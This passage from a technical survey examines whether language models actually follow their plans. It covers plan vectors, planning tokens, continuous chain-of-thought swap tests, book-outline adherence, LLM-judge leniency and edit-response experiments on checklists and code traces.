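Cornille and colleagues came closer to an edit test in an appendix. For each sentence in 58 real articles, they gave the model each of the 1,024 actions in turn and ranked the actions by how well the model predicted the sentence. The oracle action did about as well as always choosing the action ranked 18th.

A position in the top 2% shows that the content of the action matters and that the right action generally improves the model's predictions. More surprisingly, around 17 other actions did better. Some of them must have done so by luck, since a few wrong actions out of 1,024 will happen to favour the right words. The researchers tested this by making random variations of the oracle action. About half beat the original, but the best was clearly worse than the best alternative action, so luck does not fully explain the result. A sentence's own cluster may not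 always be the most useful description of it.

This test changed the action but kept the text the same. Measuring edit response requires replacing, for example, an "education" action with a "career" action, letting the model write a new sentence, and checking whether that sentence is about a career. The paper does not report such an experiment, although the clusters would make it easy to score.

In a follow-up, *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) had the planner predict up to ten sentences ahead and sampled several such plans at a time. A small network merged the plans into one vector for the language model. With ten plans, perplexity improved slightly, from 25.54 with the original planner to 25.32. It kept improving when the researchers sampled more plans after training, up to at least 50 plans. Adherence is harder to define here because the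 sampled plans can differ, which leaves no single plan for the sentence to follow, and the researchers reported no adherence rate. They did compare the order of actions in generated and real articles, but they found no clear trend as the planner predicted further ahead and concluded that the measure was noisy.

### Planning tokens that the model writes itself

A language model can also produce its own codes. In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) added new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write some of them before each step of a solution to indicate what kind of step comes next. The problems were mostly math word problems.

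The researchers tried three ways of assigning a code to each step. The simplest based the code on the step's arithmetic operation, so a symbol for multiplication came before a step that multiplies. The other two sorted the steps into a few clusters based on a language model's hidden states, using either the k-means algorithm or a small neural network called an SQ-VAE. These clusters have no names, so a reader would have to look at many examples to guess what they represent.

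Extra tokens might help a model even if they carry no information, because they give it more computation before each step. Wang and colleagues therefore included a version with the same tokens before every step. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The averages for Phi 1.5 cover three sets of mathematical problems, and those for Llama 2 cover the same three plus a set of general-knowledge questions.

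| Tokens before each step | Phi 1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| Always the same | 17.6 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| K-means clusters | 17.7 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| SQ-VAE clusters | 17.8 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

For Phi 1.5, tokens that were always the same produced nearly all of the improvement. For the Llama models, the clusters added another 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The arithmetic symbols, the easiest for a person to read, were the least reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they lowered the largest model's accuracy from 44.6% to 41.9%.

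The extra gain from the clusters shows that training with informative tokens helps, but not that the model uses the tokens when it writes a step. To predict the right token, the model has to determine what kind of step comes next. Learning to do this could improve its hidden states, and the step could then depend on those states rather than on the token.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model gave SQ-VAE tokens an average attention weight of 0.0070, compared with 0.0043 for ordinary tokens and 0.0009 for the uninformative tokens. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's calculation at the current one. These differences are suggestive, but the researchers call raw attention weights a debatable measure of importance. The paper doesn't include a direct test, such as replacing the token for one kind of step with the token for another during generation.

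Cornille and colleagues compared the method with their separate planner. In matched experiments, perplexity was 1.22 lower with the separate planner when they adjusted only a small number of the language model's parameters, and 0.81 lower when they adjusted all of them. They reported no adherence rates for this comparison.

### A vector before each block of text

Sorting sentences into 1,024 groups discards most of what distinguishes them. A continuous vector can keep more, and recent systems produce vectors for passages much longer than a sentence. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (He, Feng et al., October 2026) describes a system that plans a 1,024-token document as eight vectors, one for each 128-token block.

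During training, an encoder summarizes the text before each block as a vector. The vector therefore indicates what might come next but doesn't encode the block itself. A second network learns to turn random noise into a plausible sequence of eight such vectors. To generate text, this network produces all eight vectors as a plan before any text is written, and a decoder then writes the eight blocks in parallel. When writing the fifth block, for example, the decoder receives the first five vectors and the first token of the sixth block, but no other text from outside the fifth block.

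This design gives the decoder little input besides the plan. The system takes no prompt, and the blocks can coordinate only through the plan and those single opening tokens. The decoder could still ignore the plan and write generic text in every block.

He and colleagues tested for this by giving the decoder the wrong plan for a real document and measuring the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

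| Plan given to the decoder | Increase in loss on the real text |
|---|---|
| Another document's vectors | 8.0% |
| The average of all documents' vectors | 7.1% |
| The document's own vectors, with blocks 2 to 8 in a different order | 2.6% |

The decoder uses the plan, but mostly to identify the document. Putting the vectors in the wrong order does much less damage than taking them from another document, presumably because every vector from a document carries its general topic. The small difference between the top two rows suggests that a wrong plan does little more harm than the lack of the right one. That difference was larger when the researchers zeroed the small codes that normally also give the decoder details of each block. The increases were then 9.5% for another document's vectors and 5.4% for the average.

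The researchers also replaced every document's plan during generation with the same average plan, setting the codes to zero and keeping the decoder's random choices the same. Without plans of their own, documents switched topic more often, judging by their vocabulary. The rate rose from between 12% and 14% to between 30% and 47%, compared with 3.6% in real text.

In a test that comes closer to measuring adherence, He and colleagues ran generated documents back through the encoder. The resulting vector was closer to the document's own plan than to another document's plan in 98% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Because no prompt could produce this agreement independently, it is good evidence that changing the whole plan changes the text accordingly. The match was far from exact, though. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was about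 0.4 for a document's own plan and 0.13 for another's.

The second vector, which summarizes the first block, was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.11. The decoder writes that block using only a starting vector that is the same for every document, so it has no access to the plan's summary of the block.

None of these tests changes one vector and checks whether only the corresponding block changes. Someone who wanted to revise the middle of a document by editing its plan would need to know whether that happens.

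*TFGN* (2026) describes a more selective change, which affected the form of the text rather than its content. The researchers gave a model of about 400 million parameters the beginning of some JavaScript code or a Chinese text. Without a plan vector, the model always continued in the same form. When they added a plan vector for English prose, it switched to English prose in 19 of 30 samples that began with JavaScript and 15 of 30 that began with Chinese. They report that the text stayed on the prompt's topic. The samples are small, and the result is difficult to check because the developers have not disclosed how the planner works.

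### Swapping continuous thoughts

Researchers have run many more swap and deletion tests on continuous chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in vectors before it answers. In Coconut, the best-known method, the model's final hidden state at one position becomes its input at the next, in place of a word. Training begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with these vectors. A model can ignore the vectors when it answers, just as it can ignore a plan. The vectors are not explicit plans in the sense used here, though, because they do not state what the coming text will contain.

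In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between different questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They swapped both written reasoning and Coconut's vectors. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Written, own | Written, swapped | Vectors, own | Vectors, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
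| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

The models often gave a wrong answer when given another question's written reasoning, but they did about as well with another question's vectors as with their own. Swapping the vectors changed between 8% and 23% of answers, but the changes were about as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it.

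The experiment may exaggerate this result because the researchers trained the models to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, then tested them on general knowledge questions from MMLU. The vectors may have been irrelevant to MMLU only because the models never learned to use them for such questions.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) avoided this problem by training and testing on the same task. In ProsQA, a model reads statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and has to follow a chain of them to decide which of two categories something belongs to. The researchers trained four existing language models with Coconut and then removed the vectors. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99.0%. The final answer was already dominant in the first vector, so the model had apparently found it while reading the question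 and then carried it along.

Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task behaved very differently. Removing the vectors from a two-layer model reduced its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. These models' vectors gave most weight to the correct next link in the chain and some weight to other possible links, as one would expect from step-by-step reasoning. But not every model trained from scratch depended heavily on its vectors. Removing them from a narrower twelve-layer model with about the same number of parameters lowered accuracy only from 72.4% to 70.0%.

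Deletion is also a crude test. A model trained with vectors before its answer may fail without them because the input is unfamiliar, whatever the vectors contained. *CALR* (2026) therefore separates interventions that change only the vectors' content (supplying another problem's vectors, or one fixed set for every problem) from those that also disrupt the format (supplying random vectors or none).

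*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. It studies CODI, another continuous-thought method, in a model of about one billion parameters. Replacing all the vectors with zeros changed 36.9% of the model's answers on ProsQA, while replacing them with average vectors changed only 0.4%. The model therefore needed some nonzero input in those positions, but its answers hardly depended on the vectors' specific contents.

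In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about continuous thoughts. They recovered much of the corresponding written reasoning from the vectors with a simple linear transformation, and they describe the vectors as steerable "reasoning blueprints". They then intervened in several ways.

| Intervention | Answers that changed (%) |
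|---|---|
| Removing all the vectors | 10.7 |
| Turning an early vector towards the answer | 21.5 |
| Adjusting an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1 |
| Inserting another problem's vectors | 2.5 |
| Inserting another problem's written reasoning | 95.0 |

The two targeted adjustments show that the vectors can influence the answer. However, the researchers used the answer to choose the direction of each adjustment, so the results do not show that the model normally stores its plan in the vectors. Inserting another problem's vectors is a better test, and it changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the vectors altogether. If the vectors held a plan for a particular problem and the model followed it, the insertion should have changed many more. Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the insertion as a successful transfer of a plan, because the model's preferences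 shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning.

The same pattern appears outside text. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four systems that produce vectors while answering questions about images. Replacing the vectors with ones from part of an unrelated image left accuracy largely unchanged.

Jin and colleagues investigated when bypass develops during training. They changed one link in each ProsQA puzzle so that the other answer became correct, and counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer. As GPT-2 went through two stages of Coconut training, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its switch rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, so it was relying less on the reasoning that the task was supposed to require. Later in training, replacing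 its vectors with noise also had less and less effect on its answers.

This depended on the kind of answer. The researchers trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one offering two answers to choose from and one requiring the model to produce the number itself. As training went on, noise in the vectors affected the two-choice model less and the open-answer model more, where its effect was still large at the end. A model can use superficial clues to guess between two options, but such clues are less likely to produce an exact number. Writing a paragraph is more like the open version, so the results on ProsQA and MMLU may overstate how readily a model writing one would bypass a plan vector.

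Accuracy did not reflect this difference. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on the two-choice version, where its vectors mattered less and less. It was less accurate on the open version, where the model had come to depend on them.

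## Outlines for stories, articles and books

Following an outline for a whole book is harder than following a plan for a summary, because the model has to keep to it for tens of thousands of words. Checking the result is also harder. Few people will read hundreds of generated books and compare them with their outlines, so studies often use another language model as the judge, and their scores depend on how strict that judge is.

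### From a book plan to chapters

Zierstek and colleagues' book-writing model provides the most detailed evidence. The model has 14 billion parameters, was trained on about 6,000 public-domain books, and writes its plans and prose as one long sequence. From the user's prompt, it first writes a preview with a title, a short pitch and seven tags. It expands this into a plan for the whole book, then plans and writes the first chapter. For each remaining chapter, it writes a plan, a breakdown into scenes and then the text. It completes the first chapter before starting the others so that the developers can abandon a poor book before paying to generate the rest.

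The researchers generated books from 360 prompts, compared each chapter with its own chapter plan, and scored the match from 1 to 7. They converted each rating *r* to a percentage:

score = 100 · (r − 1) / 6

| Chapter | Average score (%) | Equivalent rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73.1 | 5.4 |
| Second | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| Lowest-scoring later chapter | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Last one evaluated | 50.8 | 4.0 |

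These percentages are average ratings, so the 50.8% for the last chapter is a score in the middle of the scale and doesn't mean that the model carried out half of the plan. Ratings fell overall, although the last chapter scored higher than some before it. Zierstek and colleagues judge the result insufficient for reliable book-length generation.

The model also loses information from one plan to the next. For original fiction, the preview scored 93.7% for following the user's prompt, but the book plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview. For fan fiction, the book plan scored 28.1%. A chapter can therefore follow its own plan closely even when the book has already departed from the user's request.

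### Why the scores fall

Zierstek and colleagues attribute the drop after chapter 1 to the order of the stages. The plan for the first chapter comes directly from the book plan, while the model writes the other chapter plans later, after it has written some prose.

This explanation is incomplete. The score compares a chapter with its own plan, so a weaker link between the chapter plan and the book plan should not lower it directly, though it could do so indirectly if, for example, the later plans were more ambitious or fitted the story less well. Chapter 1 also doesn't follow the book plan especially closely. It scored 39.2% against that plan for original fiction and 31.1% for fan fiction, although no single chapter could carry out a plan for a whole book. The order of the stages can't explain the decline after chapter 2, because all the later plans come from the same stage.

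The researchers suggest that decline occurs because the plan's influence weakens as the context gets longer. This could also explain the first drop. The model writes each plan shortly before its chapter, so the distance between them does not grow much, but the amount of other text that can influence the chapter does. The model was also trained less on long contexts. Half of its training examples were shorter than about 89,000 tokens, including the plans.

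The paper's evidence on attention does not fit this account well. While writing a chapter, the model directed roughly half of its attention to earlier material, and it continued to attend strongly to the plans in later chapters. Zierstek and colleagues conclude that the model keeps using its plans. But attention to a plan does not guarantee that the text will follow it. In one failed book, the model still attended to earlier material, including its plans, even while it kept repeating the same phrases.

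Such loops may cause part of the decline. The researchers report that books that are long enough eventually start repeating and never recover, and a chapter stuck in a loop can't follow any plan. The average over many books could therefore fall gradually even if each book failed suddenly.

Conflicts with earlier chapters are another possible cause. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that when a system writes from an outline in sequence, early inconsistencies often lead to further errors. Chapter 1 has no earlier prose to contradict. But if a character dies in chapter 3 and the plan for chapter 6 includes a necessary role for that character, the model has to either depart from the plan or contradict the story.

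An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the plan-following score.

| Change | If the plan's origin matters | If context length matters | If conflicts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan for chapter 2 directly from the book plan, before chapter 1 exists | Rises | Stays the same | May fall |
| Keep the plan for chapter 10, but replace the earlier chapters with a short summary | Stays the same | Rises | Stays about the same |
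| Insert chapters from an unrelated book before chapter 1 and its plan | Stays the same | Falls | Stays about the same |

The second change is the most informative, because a summary can keep the events that conflict with the plan while removing most of the text. The third is a cruder test, since a model trained on one fixed format might do badly with any unfamiliar input.

### How strict is the judge?

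*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also scored text against its outline section by section, using 166 scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts written by people. The language model Qwen2.5-72B summarized each section in four or five sentences, and these summaries served as oracle plans. The model under test then wrote the article one section at a time. For each section, it received the plan, a required length and the sections it had already written. Qwen2.5-72B then judged how well the text followed the plan.

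On the scientific papers, GPT-4o scored 87, Qwen2.5-72B scored 88, and Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, scored 71. These models are now old, but the researchers' method of testing their judge is still useful. They replaced randomly chosen sections of the papers Qwen2.5-72B had written with sections from other generated texts.

| Sections replaced (%) | Score for following the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88 |
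| 10 | 85 |
| 30 | 75 |
| 50 | 69 |
| 70 | 62 |
| 90 | 52 |

The score falls steadily, so the judge does notice when sections don't belong. It is also very lenient. If the original sections kept their average of 88 and the replacements averaged *u*, then with 90% replaced:

0.1 · 88 + 0.9 · u = 52

This gives *u* ≈ 48, and the rows from 30% to 70% give similar values. A section written for a different plan therefore earns about 48 points, some of them perhaps for features that most scientific papers share. If 48 is effectively the bottom of the scale, the small Llama model's 71 is only a little more than halfway to the best score. The chapter scores for books have the same problem. A score of 50.8% could mean a lot or almost nothing, depending on how the same judge would rate an unrelated chapter.

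Very short texts also scored surprisingly well for following the plan. When GPT-4o wrote whole papers in one go, they reached only about a fifth of the required length but still scored 82. The plans were about 22% as long as the original papers, so a text that short has room for little more than a restatement of the plan. A judge that looks for the planned content will find it in such a restatement.

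### Deciding whether the text carries out an item

A single rating for a whole section doesn't show which items the judge found. Asking about each item separately, and requiring a quotation from the text as evidence, is more transparent. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) uses this method to look for contradictions in stories, and its judge quotes both the error and the passage it contradicts. Zierstek and colleagues consider language models unreliable judges of good writing, so when they assess first chapters, a model only extracts evidence, such as a character's goal and later actions towards it, and fixed rules decide whether the chapter passes. The same method would suit checking a text against its outline.

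People still need to check the judge. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), researchers read the relevant parts of 20-page and 100-page stories and decided whether the text justified the judge's comments. This can reveal unjustified comments, but not problems the judge missed. To find those, someone has to score the outline items without seeing the judge's answers.

Even an accurate judge will give high scores to a vague outline. Consider two items for the same chapter:

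- The tension between the sisters grows.
- Mara finds the unsigned letter in Ana's coat and burns it.

Almost any chapter about two quarrelling sisters satisfies the first item, so it gives little evidence that the outline had any effect, as with the earthquake in the Lisbon example. The second item gives better evidence because hardly any chapter would satisfy it by accident.

This matters for the decline across chapters too. The user's prompt often determines much of the opening, such as who the main character is and what problem they face, so chapter 1 would agree with its plan to some extent even if the model ignored the plan. Later chapters depend less on the prompt, so their scores could fall even if the plan's influence stayed the same. Changes in the chapter plans' level of detail could have a similar effect.

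Plan adherence also doesn't account for the order of items. A mystery that reveals the murderer in chapter 2 instead of chapter 20 still covers every item in its plan. One remedy is to count how many pairs of covered items appear in the planned order. If a text covers four items in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs are correct.

Unplanned additions are harder to score because a new conversation may only fill in a planned scene, while an unplanned death can make the rest of the outline impossible. A useful count would include only additions that contradict the outline or replace part of it. The passages being compared also need to be about the same length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* notes that the number of errors a judge reports levels off as a passage gets longer, which makes long passages look better per word than short ones.

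### More detailed plans

Razumovskaia, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Little Red Riding Hood Goes Around the Globe*, compared plans with different amounts of detail. They gave PaLM, a large Google model, English plans for children's stories and had it write the stories in German, Russian and Italian. Some plans were lists of characters, places and objects, and others were short plot outlines. The most detailed plans followed a three-act structure and answered four questions about the setup, the conflict, the solution and the ending. The table gives native speakers' average ratings of the stories on a scale from 0 to 1.

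| Plan | Match with the plan | Coherence | Average length (tokens) | Stories with direct speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity list | 0.37 | 0.46 | 448 | 67 |
| Plot outline | 0.36 | 0.50 | 398 | 60 |
| Three-act structure | 0.59 | 0.69 | 306 | 39 |

Stories written from the three-act plans were more coherent and matched their plans better, but they were shorter and had less dialogue. Razumovskaia and colleagues had expected shorter stories because they thought a model would stop once it had covered the planned content. Some stories also stayed very close to the wording of the plan. In one Italian story, a cow calmly crosses the road because she has paid her taxi fare, as the plan specifies, and a few sentences later she calmly crosses it again.

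The low ratings for entity lists seem to contradict the idea that vague plans are easy to satisfy, but seeing the original human story alongside each generated one may have influenced the raters. A story can include every entity on the list and still have a different plot from the original. Machine translations of the original stories, which used no plan, received 0.99 for matching the plan. The ratings therefore probably measure resemblance to the original as well as adherence to the plan. Unlike the other plans, the three-act plans used a question-and-answer format, which may also have contributed to the result.

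### Rating outlines and texts separately

The same study also tested mT5, which the researchers had trained on only three examples per language. It usually wrote the same story whatever the plan, and its stories scored 0.00 for matching the plan. Yet they had the highest fluency rating of any system, 0.82, and were as coherent as PaLM's stories from three-act plans. The fluency and coherence ratings alone would not have shown that mT5 failed to follow its plans.

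This limits what can be learned from *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, which rates outlines and finished texts separately. It compares seven writing systems, three of which have no outline stage. Systems with better outlines tended to write better texts, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.58 for different pairs of ratings. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.)

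Rating outlines and texts separately can help locate a weakness. If a system produces good outlines but poor texts, for example, the writing stage probably needs work. But separate ratings can't establish whether a text follows its outline. If a detective dies in chapter 3 of the outline but survives to the end of the novel, the outline and the novel could both still receive top marks.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the texts follow their outlines. It could be high even if none of them did, because a system that instructs its model more carefully might produce both better outlines and better texts. It could also be low even if every text followed its outline exactly, if the ratings of the texts depend mostly on the prose. The paper acknowledges that it did not control how faithfully each system expanded its outlines, and that this may explain part of the difference between the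 two rankings.

The data are also weak. The systems extracted their outlines from existing texts instead of inventing them, one model did both the writing and the judging, and the ratings of finished texts come from only six samples. The ranking of the outlines is also uncertain. In one of the paper's tables, a system called CogWriter scores well above the simplest system, which writes the whole text in one go (3.65 to 2.76). In another table, which uses a different scale, CogWriter scores below that system for single chapters, several chapters and whole books.

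### Changing one item in a long outline

No published study seems to have changed one item in a long outline and measured the effect on that section and on the others.

*SceneWeave* (Li, Xu and Xie, 2026) comes closest. It adapts prose fiction into scripts, starting with a plan and a complete draft. It then proposes two different edits to one important scene in the plan and lists the other scenes each edit might affect. It writes trial scenes for both versions and uses them to revise the plan and rewrite the whole script.

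Li and colleagues had four theatre students compare scenes from SceneWeave with scenes from a simpler process of planning and refinement. The students preferred SceneWeave in 11 of 16 comparisons and the simpler process in four, with one tie. The comparison does not show whether the scripts changed as the edits implied. But a test of edit response could use the list of affected scenes, because it identifies in advance which parts of the text may change. A change in any other scene would then count against SceneWeave.

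Such a test also needs realistic edits. For *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 24,291 groups of related story prompts from the logs of a public chatbot. Each group shows how a user revised one basic request. They classified the edits by what changed, such as the plot, the setting or a character's name, and built a program that makes similar edits automatically. Most of the categories would also apply to outlines. One category covers rewordings that leave the story the same, which could provide the paraphrase control.

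An experimenter could then run the Lisbon test on a book, replacing an event in the plan for chapter 5 that no later chapter depends on and comparing the result with a rewording of the same item. For each chapter *j*, let D(j) be the amount by which the new text differs from the original, for instance the number of events that differ. The response to the edit is then:

R(j) = D(j) after the edit − D(j) after the rewording

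If the model follows the plan, R(5) should be large, the new event should replace the old one, and R should be close to zero for the later chapters. In a system like that of Zierstek and colleagues, chapters 1 to 4 already exist when the model plans chapter 5, so they can't change. The later chapters could change either because the prose of chapter 5 is different or because the model writes different plans for them. Keeping the later plans fixed would isolate the effect of the prose. Making comparable edits in chapters 2 and 12 would also test whether the plan's influence really weakens over the course of a book.

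## Editing checklists, queries and execution traces

Edit response is hard to score in a book because many different chapters could carry out the same outline item. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, a model fills in a checklist about a student's work and then gives a grade equal to the number of items marked True. Changing one True to False should lower the grade by exactly one, and a program can check whether it does.

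A checklist like this is a much simpler plan than an outline, but the model can still reach its answer in the same two ways. It can count the items on the checklist, or ignore the checklist and judge the student's work directly.

### Four tasks and two kinds of edit

The researchers tested 12 openly available models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate structure | Rule that gives the answer |
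|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Checklist of True and False items | Count the True items |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the evidence | Convert the answers into a verdict |
| TabFact | Check a claim against a table | Query in a small formal language | Run the query on the table |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | Trace of the variables' values at each line | Apply the return line to the final values |

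Each model first wrote its own structure and answer. The researchers then compared the structure with a correct one. If it was correct, they introduced a small error, such as flipping one checklist item, and if it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct version. They put the new structure at the start of the model's reply and had the model continue from there with the answer. The original question stayed in the prompt.

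One Python function, for example, sets y to its input plus 1 and returns 2y. For the input 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7 but left the code above it unchanged. A model that follows the edited trace should answer 14.

### Agreement before and after an edit

Let *m* be the structure the model wrote, *y* its answer and *C* the rule. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the answer the model gave after seeing it. Three scores describe the results, each a share of all the questions:

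F_own = share with C(m) = y

F_edited = share with C(m\*) = y\*

F_both = share with C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

F_own measures plan adherence, because the structure is unedited, and F_edited measures edit response. Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between F_own and F_both. This gap is the share of questions where the answer was consistent with the model's own structure but not with the edited one.

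In one RiceChem question, a student had to explain why removing a fifth electron from silicon takes far more energy than removing the third or fourth. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item on how potential energy relates to ionization energy from True to False, leaving six True, and the model gave a grade of 6. This question counts towards all three scores. If the model had repeated its 7, the question would have counted only towards F_own.

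The model gave another student's answer to the same question a grade of 6. The paper describes the model's checklist as supporting this grade, but only four of the checklist's items are True. The correct checklist had two True items, and when the researchers inserted it, the model gave a grade of 2. The model followed the corrected checklist but not its own, so the question counts towards F_edited but not towards F_own or F_both.

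### How often the models followed the edits

The gap averaged about 18 percentage points on RiceChem and over 20 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. It was smaller on TabFact, where many models rarely agreed even with their own queries. The gap varied widely between models. The last column below shows F_both divided by F_own, which is the share of edits a model followed on questions where it had agreed with its own structure.

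| Model and benchmark | F_own (%) | F_edited (%) | F_both (%) | Edits followed after initial agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, RiceChem | 70 | 77 | 64 | 91 |
| Falcon 3 7B, AVeriTeC | 87 | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 72 | 41 | 31 | 43 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 28 | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| Qwen-3 235B, CRUXEval | 74 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

The largest Qwen model's answers agreed with its own code traces 74% of the time and with edited traces 16% of the time. The drop suggests that the model mostly didn't use the traces to reach its answers, which a test with only unedited traces would not have shown.

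The result for Llama 3.1 70B on RiceChem is quite different. Its F_own is 70% and its F_both is 64%, a gap of six points, even though the model agreed with edited checklists more often than with its own. The gap can't be negative, because F_both counts only questions that already count towards F_own, and random mistakes alone can make it positive. A model that counts any checklist correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would have an F_own of 80%, an F_both of 64% and a gap of 16 points without any preference for its original answer. Across all 12 models, agreement on RiceChem averaged 63% with their own checklists and 58% with the edited ones. Most of the 18-point gap on RiceChem may therefore come from unreliable counting.

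Another reason TabFact is hard to interpret is that its format requires every query to end in "=True" or "=False", so a model might copy the ending without running the query. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identified a similar problem in tests that corrupt a model's written reasoning. When the reasoning ends with a line stating the answer, such tests largely measure where the answer appears rather than where the model works it out. Checklists don't have this problem because they never state the total.

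### Why a capable model may ignore a trace

On CRUXEval, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models followed damaging edits less often than much smaller Llama and Falcon models did. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable code models work out the answer directly from the function.

We would expect this if a model weights each route by how reliable it has been. A model that can run a short function in its hidden states has good evidence that the answer is 8, even if the trace shows something else. In ordinary use the trace and the code agree, so relying on the code does no harm and goes unnoticed. When an edit makes them disagree, the answer depends on the stronger route. A weaker model that can't run the function has little evidence besides the trace.

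The other benchmarks fit this account. Models tested without a checklist gave the correct verdict on 82% of AVeriTeC questions on average, but the correct grade on only 27% of RiceChem questions. With a checklist, they followed edits to it less closely on AVeriTeC, where they could usually reach the correct verdict without one.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found the same pattern in chain-of-thought reasoning. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved, changed a number or an operation in one step of its reasoning, deleted the later steps and had the model continue. These changes led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, which the model usually solves, but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. The size of the numerical changes had little effect, so the model was probably not just rejecting the most conspicuous errors.

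*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which summarizes two Anthropic papers from 2023, similarly reports that larger models ignored their written reasoning more often than smaller ones. This happens because more tasks are easy for a larger model, but a large model may still depend on its reasoning when the task is hard enough.

On some tasks, a model may be unable to work out the answer without its written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on what it calls maximally serial tasks, replacing the written reasoning with something unrelated to its content reduces any transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to the accuracy it could reach without reasoning. No training can prevent this loss. The short functions in CRUXEval are evidently too easy to have this effect on a large model.

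### Why damage worked better than repair

Somov and colleagues found that models were generally easier to disrupt with a damaging edit than to put right with a correction. This seems surprising at first, because a correction implies the true answer, so a model that ignored the structure and solved the problem directly would still appear to follow it. Ignoring the structure should therefore make corrections look more successful and damaging edits less so.

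The choice of questions probably explains this. The researchers made corrections only where the model's own structure was wrong, and those are the questions it finds difficult. A model that misreads a student's explanation while filling in the checklist will probably misread it again when it judges the work directly, so its direct judgment works against the correction. A damaging edit also has to overcome the model's direct judgment, which leads to the right answer in this case, but on questions the model finds easier.

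The edits also differ in size. A damaging edit to a checklist flips one item and changes the grade by one, while a correction replaces every wrong item at once, so the new grade can be further from the one the model would otherwise give. A fairer comparison would use questions of equal difficulty and edits that change the answer by the same amount.

### An external tool, stronger instructions and training

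The researchers tried three ways of making models follow the edits. The most successful was to have a small program, rather than the model, produce the grade. The model copied the checklist into a request to the program as a list of True and False values, and the program counted them. This reduced the gap to below three points for most of the eight models tested. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem. Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points and Falcon 3 3B a gap of 18, apparently because they had trouble writing a correct request.

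Following the structure more closely did not make the answers more accurate. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | No structure | Structure, model answers | Structure, tool answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| AVeriTeC | 82 | 59 | 50 |
| TabFact | 41 | 49 | 28 |
| CRUXEval | Not reported | 40 | 30 |

The averages without a structure exclude the largest Qwen model. On AVeriTeC, the models did best with no checklist and worst when the checklist alone determined the verdict. Malformed requests to the tool may explain part of this gap. The models' direct judgments were also better than the verdicts their checklists gave, so bypassing the checklist often led to the right answer.

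The second remedy was to warn the model that the structure might have been altered, which the standard prompt never mentions. A more detailed prompt added this warning and told the model to trust the structure over the original question if they conflicted. The strongest version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said the model would be judged only on compliance.

Somov and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent. With the strongest prompt, F_both for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. The largest Qwen model's accuracy on AVeriTeC dropped from 40% to zero. That is far too low for a choice between two options, so most of its replies were probably in the wrong format.

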